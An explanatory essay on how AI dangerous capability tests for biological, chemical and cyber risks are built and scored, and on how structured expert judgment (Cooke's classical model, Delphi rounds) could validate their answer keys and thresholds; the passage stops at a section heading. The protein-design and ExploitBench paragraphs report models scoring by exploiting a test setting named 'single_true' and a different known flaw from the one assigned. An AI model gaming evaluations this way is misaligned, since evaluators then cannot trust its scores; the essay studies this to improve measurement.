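# Validating expert-written dangerous capability tests with structured expert judgment

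## What dangerous capability tests are and where expert judgment enters them

A dangerous capability test is a set of questions or tasks meant to show whether an AI model could materially help someone cause serious harm. The harms are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, also run them. Test builders can't measure the harm itself, so they use substitute tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or breaking into a practice computer. In biology and chemistry, specialists usually write these items, decide which answers count as correct, and judge whether a good score is cause for concern.

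### From a score to a decision

Large developers define capability levels in advance and tie protections to each level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score above which the result counts as a warning. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level and none of the four for the Critical level, so OpenAI treated it as High and kept the matching safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2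 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The count of three depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. One of the tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. Astra answered 63.3% of them correctly, below the threshold of 80%. But it also declined to answer many of them, and OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge, which raised the score to 90%.

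Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a similar pair of levels. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. CB-2 covers models that could replace the few specialists needed for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded from its automated tests that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1. It could not say so with full confidence but applied the protections anyway, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls and security against theft of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, Anthropic commits to protections of this kind at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what its competitors do. Users mainly notice these protections when a different model handles their request.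 For example, Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### Kinds of item

The simplest item is a multiple-choice question. Biology tests often use a stricter variant, in which the model must pick out every true statement from a list. A harmless example might describe a baker whose loaf comes out flat, then list four statements: scalding water kills yeast; old yeast may give off too little gas; extra salt makes dough rise faster; dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen. The model gets credit only if it chooses every statement except the one about salt. Random guessing has a one in four chance of being right on an ordinary four-option question, but one in 16 on this one. With ten statements, the chance falls to one in 1,024.

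An open-answer item gives no list of answers, so the test-taker must explain why the loaf failed and what the baker should change. A human or machine grader then marks the reply against criteria, for example that it must mention the water temperature and must not recommend more salt. World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge, uses this format, with criteria that SecureBio calls must-have and must-not-have.

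Hacking tasks usually have a result that software can check. In the classic form, a model solves the task by submitting a secret phrase held on a practice machine. Some newer tests give partial credit. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in a browser component and automatically checks for 16 signs of progress on each, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of the program. This marking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the check itself can be faulty. OpenAI found that the public grader for another hacking test, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, and added a second AI agent to audit the results.

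### The public biology tests and current scores

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight companies' tests for the research group Epoch AI and found three public tests in common use. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments and relies on tacit knowledge. LAB-Bench covers the broad skills of a biology research assistant, such as reading figures and designing protocols. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with textbook-style questions. By mid-2025, models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP, meaning that they scored too close to the top to be told apart.

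VCT was the exception then, but models have since outscored the experts on it. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. SecureBio reported that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra now score around 58%. But when OpenAI rewrote 108 of LAB-Bench's protocol questions as open-answer items, Astra scored only 41.4%, below the 54% that OpenAI takes as strong expert performance. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newest outside testing, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

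### Where specialists' opinions enter

Someone has to decide the answer key, meaning the answer or list of criteria that counts as correct. PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the 322 items of VCT, so its key rests on their judgment. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, planted an error, and described the failed result. The writer of such an item knows for certain which error is there, but can't be as sure that no other error would produce the same result. If another error would, a good answer could earn no marks.

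Experts sometimes disagree with the answer key. OpenAI bases the 80% threshold of its tacit-knowledge test on the experts' most common response to each question. If 80% is the share of questions on which that response matched the key, then either the experts or the key was wrong on the other 20%, and the score doesn't show which.

Some newer tests avoid the problem by taking the answer key from unpublished experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment supports a given hypothesis. The answer key consists of 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not yet shared publicly.

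Opinion also enters through measures of difficulty. A difficulty rating is a number or rank for how hard an item is, and it can come from experts' judgment or from records of people's attempts. An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same test, and developers have to decide how to use it. The VCT baseline comes from 36 virologists. Anthropic treats a model's result as notable once it reaches their average, 22.1%, while OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, its estimate of the experts' 80th-percentile score. Other baselines come from even smaller groups, with 19 scientists for the rewritten LAB-Bench questions and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Experts often answer only part of a test. One of the specialists whom SecureBio compared with GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio had answered only two questions.

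When OpenAI has no human baseline for a test, it asks experts what the threshold should be. One of its Critical-level tests has the model predict how single changes to a human protein affect the protein's function, and the predictions are scored against laboratory measurements. The threshold still depends on judgment. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to set, and chose a preliminary one after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

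The hardest judgment is whether passing an item matters for a real threat. OpenAI bases its High-level tests on the explicit hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for a novice. Ho and Berg doubt that every such item tests for a real obstacle. For example, LAB-Bench's protocol questions use published procedures with errors added, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

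Anthropic had specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and directly rate its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools. On its scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 3 means help like that of a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Three experts are too few to tell whether the ratings differed because of the scenarios, the experts' skill in using the model, or only their standards.

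### Validity and reliability

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. The starting point is that a score and an ability are different things. People who rely on a model, as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out, do not care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. They care whether it can do mathematics. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out the standard distinctions:

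- Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the whole of its subject. A biology test made up entirely of laboratory troubleshooting leaves out how an attacker would get materials and equipment.
- Criterion validity is the extent to which scores track an outside outcome, such as success in a real laboratory.
- Construct validity is whether the test measures the ability it claims to measure. Evidence for it includes scores that rise and fall with those on related tests and not with those on unrelated ones.

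SecureBio addresses content validity for its collection of tests as a whole. Its staff aim each test at one specific capability, then assemble a set that covers a given route to an attack (Cai, 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*).

Construct validity can fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate protein designs bind to a target. Exactly one always did, which the model was not supposed to know, but some interim versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". In an ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to take control of the program. Both episodes could raise a score without any gain in the skill being tested. Ho and Berg conclude that, for biology tests in general, a low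 score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous.

Reliability, unlike validity, is about whether repeated runs or different graders give the same result. Graders can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all use the same mistaken answer key. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid et al., 2025) scored public sets of cybersecurity questions separately on validity and reliability. Most did poorly on reliability, which included the use of multiple runs and confidence intervals. Such omissions are widespread. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

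For items that need a grader, the usual evidence of reliability is inter-rater agreement, or how often independent graders give the same answer the same mark. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who marked at random would also agree some of the time. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
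| Grader A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But each passes 70%, so if their marks had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance alone gives 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the graders covered:

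κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the conclusion. If each grader had passed 90% of the answers, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so the same 80% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two graders mark every item; related statistics handle larger or changing panels. On a widely used scale, 0.52 counts as "moderate", but Caban argues that there is no special reason to use this scale, which comes from behavioral science, for AI tests. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 (on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha) wherever scores decide whether a model is deployed. Of 55 papers that Caban examined on tests of AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure, though the share may be lower elsewhere because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failings. Raldua Veuthey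 and colleagues report that their three human evaluators agreed exactly on over 80% of the scores, a raw percentage not corrected for chance. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to give details of their grading.

### Structured expert judgment

Other fields have had to rely on specialists' opinions for much longer. Nuclear engineers need probabilities for accidents that have rarely or never happened, and volcanologists have to advise on eruptions before the data are available. Structured expert judgment is a family of methods developed for such problems, all of which use a fixed, documented procedure for eliciting and combining opinions. Typically an analyst asks several experts for numerical estimates, has them state how uncertain they are, and combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance. The methods differ mostly in how they treat disagreement.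 Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst can check, and the Delphi method sends anonymous estimates back to the group for revision over several rounds. OpenAI's survey of 14 experts addressed a similar problem, but OpenAI's explanation of the thresholds that drew on the survey describes no rule for combining the experts' answers.

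## Seed questions and performance-weighted pooling

When specialists disagree, as Anthropic's three chemistry experts did over Mythos 5.1, someone has to decide whose opinion should count for more. Reputation is an uncertain guide, and Cooke and Goossens (2008) warn in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at judging how uncertain they are. Roger Cooke's classical model therefore weights experts by how well they do on a test. The analyst asks them the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, along with seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The model is called classical because, as in classical statistics, the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

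### Stating uncertainty as three numbers

In the classical model, experts usually estimate quantities rather than answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose they are estimating what percentage of its loaves a bakery failed to sell last month. Each expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 5, a 50% chance that it is below 15, and a 95% chance that it is below 25. The expert is therefore 90% sure that the figure lies between 5 and 25.

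Seed questions and target questions take the same form. Nobody expects the experts to know the answers to the seeds, but they should know enough to give a sensible range. Analysts usually use ten seeds. The analyst may interview the experts one at a time or bring them together for a discussion first, but each expert answers alone, and the experts don't have to agree. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the experts accept the rule for combining their answers in advance.

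### Scoring statistical accuracy

The three numbers divide all possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, then in the long run 5% of the true values will fall below the expert's 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The analyst counts where the true values of the seeds actually fell. Here are the counts for two imaginary bakery experts after ten seed questions:

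| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

Expert A's counts are close to the expected ones. Expert B is badly overconfident, since seven of the ten true values fell outside ranges that B was 90% sure of.

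To turn the counts into a score, let p stand for the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and s for the observed ones. The relative information of s with respect to p measures how far apart they are:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The analyst multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of seeds. If the expert's probabilities are right and the true values fall into the bins independently, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. Statistical accuracy is the p-value, meaning the probability that an expert with perfectly correct probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large. For expert A:

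2N × I(s, p) = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.45)] ≈ 0.89

A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so A scores 0.83. B's mismatch is 21.1, and a mismatch at least that large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect score of 1 would require fractional numbers of true values in the bins. Hanea and Nane calculate that a perfect score takes at least 20 seeds. They also show how crude the score is with an example in which two experts state the same 5% and 95% quantiles on all ten questions, but one of them gets four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the bin below the median, so this expert's counts become 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading anything into such differences when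 both scores are above 0.05, the conventional threshold in statistical testing. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, also accepts that ten seeds are enough to detect only gross differences. This is hard to reconcile with the next step of the method, which gives an expert with 0.83 about twice the weight of an equally informative expert with 0.39.

### From information to weights

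An expert could do well on accuracy with ranges so wide that they are of little use to anyone. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which rewards concentrated answers. The analyst first sets the full range for each question. By default this is the shortest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if known, plus an extra 10% at each end. For a percentage it can simply run from 0 to 100. If rᵢ is the share of the full range that a bin takes up, and pᵢ is again the probability of the bin, then the information score for one question is:

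Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The bakery expert who answered 5, 15 and 25 put 90% of the probability into a fifth of the range, which gives a score of about 1.2. An answer of 30, 50 and 70 would score only 0.55. An expert's overall information score is the average over the questions. Because the range depends on the other experts' answers, scores can be compared only within a panel.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores:

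weight = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α
weight = 0, otherwise

Here α is a cut-off that the analyst chooses. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each target question. In a common variant, the weights differ by question, so experts who give a wide range on an unfamiliar question lose influence only on that question.

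Accuracy dominates the product by design. Suppose expert A has an information score of 0.55, and expert B has 3.81, the highest that Hanea and Nane found among 322 real experts. A's weight before scaling is 0.83 × 0.55 ≈ 0.46, and B's is 0.0001 × 3.81 ≈ 0.0004. B's narrower ranges can't make up for the poor accuracy, so B gets less than a tenth of 1% of the total even without a cut-off. According to Cooke, information in real panels typically varies by a factor of less than three, while accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude.

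The cut-off has a different purpose, which is to encourage honest answers. With it, experts who answer many questions can maximize their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the value of the cut-off, α. Cooke describes three choices: a value so low that every expert keeps some weight, a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or the value that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. The last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert got all the weight.

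### How the method has done in past panels

Those 45 panels form the original TU Delft database, named after the Dutch university where Cooke developed the method. They cover subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to option trading, and contain over 67,000 individual estimates. Cooke and others have since added dozens of newer panels.

Individual experts do poorly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 panels from 2006 to 2019 reached an accuracy of 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018) had found a similar share in 33 of these panels, less than a third, in *Expert Elicitation*. Pooling helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of individual experts in the older panels fell below 0.05, compared with only 6.7% of pooled distributions. A third of those pooled distributions used equal weights,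 so much of the improvement comes from pooling itself rather than the choice of weights.

On the seed questions, performance weighting had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weighting in 53 of the 58 panels Cooke counted. This is a weak test of how much the weights add, because the same questions determined the weights.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of the seeds in each panel, scored the pooled distributions on the remaining 20%, and averaged the scores over all possible splits. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights and two for the test. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 panels. When Cooke and colleagues repeated this with 49 panels, performance weighting scored better in 42. If the two methods were equally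 good, the probability of 42 or more such results would be about two in ten million.

Performance weighting won 42 times out of 49 because its ranges were narrower. Equal weighting was slightly more accurate on the held-back seeds, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Both scores are comfortably above 0.05, and a test on two or three questions can't distinguish scores much more finely than that. In Colson and Cooke's analysis, performance weighting's information score was about double that of equal weighting, which by Cooke's rule of thumb means ranges roughly half as wide. That is a large benefit for someone who needs a tight estimate, but someone who mainly worries about overconfidence has less reason to prefer performance weighting than the win count suggests.

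The advantage of performance weighting also varies a lot between panels. It was largest where the best expert was very accurate, while the numbers of experts and seeds made little difference. In one panel on surgical procedures, performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the full set of seeds but worse on held-back seeds, however many seeds Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 splits. Seven of those eight had all the weight in some splits and none in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method in general but not the particular weights that one panel produces.

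### Are the best guesses better?

Neither score rewards a median for being close to the truth, so better ranges may not bring better best guesses. Cooke and colleagues also tested this, using the plain average of the experts' medians as a baseline. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was "58% closer" to the true value, by which they mean that the baseline's error was about 1.58 times as large.

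However, part of this gain doesn't come from weighting experts by performance. The baseline's error is 1.29 times as large as the error from averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median. Dividing 1.58 by 1.29 leaves a factor of about 1.22 for the performance weights. Cooke and colleagues also don't mention holding back any seeds for this comparison, so even 1.22 may be too high.

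Better evidence comes from an earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke summarize. On held-back seed questions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of cases. The 75 million cases came from repeatedly re-splitting the same 62 panels, so their number is a poor measure of how certain the result is.

Cooke and colleagues give an example of why experts' distributions should be averaged rather than their quantiles. One expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and which both would consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps probability on both experts' ranges.

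### The random expert hypothesis

Some experts may score well on ten questions only by luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis and tested it by shuffling answers. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned all the panel's answers to made-up experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If good scores were only luck, real panels should look much like shuffled ones.

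In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Shuffling tends to lower the average because it mixes a few accurate experts' answers with those of many overconfident ones. Cooke and colleagues estimate that if they rejected the hypothesis that the experts were interchangeable for every panel, they would be wrong about 22% of the time.

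Cooke and colleagues argue that this result also refutes equal weighting, since ignoring performance makes sense only if the scores can't tell experts apart.

Even if experts differ in skill, ten seed questions may be too few to measure the differences well enough for performance weighting to beat a plain average. Shuffling the seed questions also can't show that skill on them carries over to the target questions.

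### The case for equal weights

Equal weighting needs no seed questions, so no expert can gain extra weight through a lucky run on them. Even Hanea and Nane, who favor performance weighting, accept that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate. They think the advantage of performance weighting is in the uncertainty ranges.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test the classical model on questions that weren't used to set the weights. As Colson and Cooke recount, he left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the pooled distribution on the missing seed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to more panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, but no significant difference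 when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses contain more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the pooled probability rises to 0.68. The analyst then tests this forecast on the omitted toss, which was tails. Leaving out a head causes the same error in the other direction. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecast looks about 100 times less likely to be right than it would have with all the data. The example shows the direction of the bias, but not how large it is in a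 real panel.

Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's numbers. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) compares their scores for 28 panels with the published ones and reports large discrepancies. For six panels, the details differed so much that Cooke couldn't tell which panels Lin and Cheng had used. Eggstaff's program is the only one for such tests that its users have checked thoroughly against the standard software, and they had to correct some errors in it too.

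Robert Winkler, another prominent skeptic, proposed scoring experts on each question separately and adding up the scores. Cooke objects that this can ignore obvious failures. An expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model would penalize the expert in the second case because it compares probabilities with frequencies over the whole set of questions.

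Cooke is an author of most of the favorable comparisons, and the critics' tests are fewer and less carefully checked. The data are public, so others can settle the disagreement. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that performance weighting gives narrower ranges with little loss of accuracy, and weaker evidence that it gives better single estimates.

There is almost no direct evidence on how well performance weighting does on target questions, since analysts turn to experts when the answers aren't available. A panel on Dutch office rents is a rare exception. The seeds were rent indices for large cities, and the targets were rents for an investment firm's own properties, which became known a year later. According to Cooke and Goossens, the ranges from equal weighting fit the true values less well than those from performance weighting, but the medians from equal weighting were slightly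 closer.

### Dropping an expert or a seed

The office-rent panel had only five experts, and Cooke and Goossens tested how much its result depended on each seed and each expert. For 8 of the 16 seeds, removing that seed alone changed the pooled distribution about as much as the experts differed from each other. One portfolio manager had all the weight, but removing certain seeds lowered a second manager's accuracy below a third manager's, and because of the cut-off, this changed who could share the weight.

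In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, de Nooy (2025) did this systematically for 49 panels of 4 to 48 experts. The accuracy of the pooled distribution was steadier in larger panels. With performance weights, removing an expert made little difference once a panel had 21 or more, partly because one expert is a smaller share of a larger panel. Having more seeds helped less than having more experts. Panels with at least 17 seeds were steadier when the weights varied by question, but de Nooy found no clear trend when each expert had one fixed weight.

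Experts with zero weight can still affect the pooled distribution, because their answers help set the full range for each question. In an earlier ice-sheet panel that Hanea and Nane describe, only two experts had any weight, yet removing one of the others from the panel lowered the pooled distribution's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. Combining good experts can also give a worse result. In a defense panel, three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy on 13 seeds, but their pooled distribution scored worse than each of them did alone. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers caused this, but can't yet say which kind.

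### Panels on information security and biological agents

The method has been used in both fields that dangerous capability tests cover most. Cooke and Goossens list a panel on information security in which 13 experts assessed 32 quantities, ten of them seeds. Equal weighting scored slightly higher on accuracy (0.80 against 0.71), but performance weighting scored much higher on informativeness (1.72 against 1.01) and so had the better combined score. The best single expert scored only 0.31 on accuracy. These scores were calculated on the same seeds that set the weights, and the panel is close to two decades old, or older. It shows that security specialists can produce usable ranges as a group, but not that they could predict how well today's AI agents would do against a given target. Ryan, Mazzuchi, Cooke and colleagues published another elicitation on information-security risks in 2012.

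The closest case in biology is a panel of 12 experts, with 12 seed questions, for a British public health body. The experts estimated how people respond to different doses of agents that terrorists might use. Colson and Cooke present the panel as an example of good performance on held-back seeds, with performance weights giving a combined score about twice that of equal weights. Poisoning and infection are typical subjects for the classical model because researchers can't run the experiments on people but do have measurements on related questions.

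### The fit to test items

Most answer keys don't contain quantities. A virologist who decides which of ten statements are true, or which error explains a failed experiment, chooses between categories and has no 5% or 95% quantile to give. In 1991, Cooke proposed a version of the classical model for such questions. Experts sort statements or events into probability bins, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the analyst checks whether about 20% of the items in the 20% bin turn out to be true. But Hanea and Nane report that hardly anyone has used it, that the standard software doesn't support it, and that it needs many more seeds. Ten seeds spread over nine bins would leave about one item in each, which is far too few to compare probabilities with frequencies.

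Hanea and Nane also say that analysts should not mix the two versions. The seed and target questions should either all be about quantities or all be about categories. Under this rule, analysts couldn't use weights based on a panel's numerical estimates to settle a multiple-choice answer key.

Statistical accuracy is also less clearly the right thing to reward for an answer key. Cooke describes two forecasters who each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days. One is perfectly statistically accurate and the other is far off, yet the second gets the higher total under a common rule that scores each day separately. Cooke considers this a flaw in the rule. But a forecaster can earn such a total by separating wet days from dry ones very well, even with the wrong percentages. That skill matters for an answer key, where experts mainly have to separate true statements from false ones.

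Difficulty ratings and expert baselines suit the method better. Experts can put a range on the share of biologists who will solve an item, or on the hours a team will need to break into a practice computer. Quantiles are still a problem when the group is small. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The expert's 5% quantile has to be lower than one, so it can only be zero, which implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. An expert predicting how many of the 12 scientists in the TroubleshootingBench baseline will solve a hard item would face the same problem.

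### How closely seeds must resemble targets

Performance-weighted pooling assumes that skill on the seed questions predicts skill on the target questions. Seeds should come from the experts' own field, because Cooke and Goossens cite research in which experts' performance on almanac-style questions did not predict their performance in their specialty. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by two criteria: whether they cover the same subject as the targets, and whether the true answer becomes known only after the experts have answered. The best seeds meet both criteria, and seeds that meet neither are a last resort. In practice, most panels use seeds that meet one.

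Seed questions should match the target questions in format as well as subject. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between two quantities. Seeds should also require judgment and not just memory. One early panel on space debris failed in this respect, because its experts had to estimate how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random.

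For the hardest judgments in dangerous capability testing, such as whether a model that passes a test would help a novice carry out an attack, seed questions on the same subject require evidence from real attacks. Other fields have drawn seed questions from neighboring subjects. When a panel had to estimate how a parasite affects an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, the seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane concede that no one yet knows how well experts can extrapolate between neighboring subjects.

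Suitable seed questions are easier to imagine for laboratory skills. The most desirable property of a seed is that no outside expert could have looked up the answer, and the unpublished results in Bio-Probe have it. But Bio-Probe's questions are about whether a hypothesis holds, so they would need the rarely used version of performance weighting for categorical answers.

Time is another obstacle. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed took one to three months of a person's work, and experts tire after about two hours of questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for up to 35 targets, with a workshop of at least a day. VCT alone has 322 items. One panel of nine experts did assess 489 quantities on the early health effects of radiation, but as part of a major project for European and American nuclear authorities.

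The best-documented dangerous capability tests show no sign of seed-based weights, though less well-known ones may have used them. OpenAI based the threshold for its tacit-knowledge test on the experts' most common responses, which weights every expert equally.

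## Delphi rounds and what discussion does to expert estimates

Performance weighting leaves experts' answers unchanged and adjusts how much each one counts. The Delphi method normally counts every expert equally but lets them revise their answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its central feature, repeated questionnaires with feedback in between, in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that the method's purpose is to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

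Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more rounds the range was 167 to 360, so the highest answer had fallen from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody could check any of these numbers, so the experts may have come closer to agreement without becoming more accurate.

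### How the rounds work

Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organizer then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the experts answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organizer invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. The organizer may share their reasons anonymously and ask for counterarguments. The group's answer is typically the median of the last round.

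Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that each part of the procedure responds to a problem with meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of the person who talks most, who is often not the most knowledgeable. Written feedback leaves out self-interested talk that has little to do with the question. Taking a median means nobody has to give in, so some disagreement can remain at the end.

The organizer also needs a rule for when to stop. Some organizers fix the number of rounds in advance, while others stop once enough experts agree or once the answers hardly change. In Dalkey (1968), *Experiments in Group Prediction*, the answers usually converged from round to round, so a panel may well reach the required agreement on a wrong answer.

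### When a panel counts as agreeing

Many Delphi studies define consensus as a minimum percentage of agreement. When the Public Health Agency of Canada developed definitions for rating health threats, it decided beforehand that 80% of participants had to agree with each one, according to *Using a consensus-based approach to build a threat assessment tool*. *Continued Vigilance*, a study of how to assess hospitals' readiness for biological emergencies, used 75%. No theory establishes which cut-off is right, and a statement with 78% agreement would fail in the first study and pass in the second.

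The same percentage also means different things in panels of different sizes. Suppose every expert tosses a coin to decide whether a statement is true. The table gives the probability that enough of them give the same answer to count as a consensus.

| Experts | Votes needed for 75% | Probability by guessing | Votes needed for 80% | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% | 4 | 38% |
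| 12 | 9 | 15% | 10 | 4% |
| 36 | 27 | 0.4% | 29 | 0.03% |

Agreement of 80% among five people is weak evidence that they know anything, but among 36 people it is very unlikely to be luck. Even then, the experts could all have learned the same mistake from the same textbook, and no agreement cut-off can rule that out.

Agreement can also rise between rounds without anyone changing their mind, if people who disagree with the questionnaire are more likely to abandon it. *Continued Vigilance* invited 228 experts, of whom 117 answered the first round and 65 the second.

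### Toward the truth or toward each other

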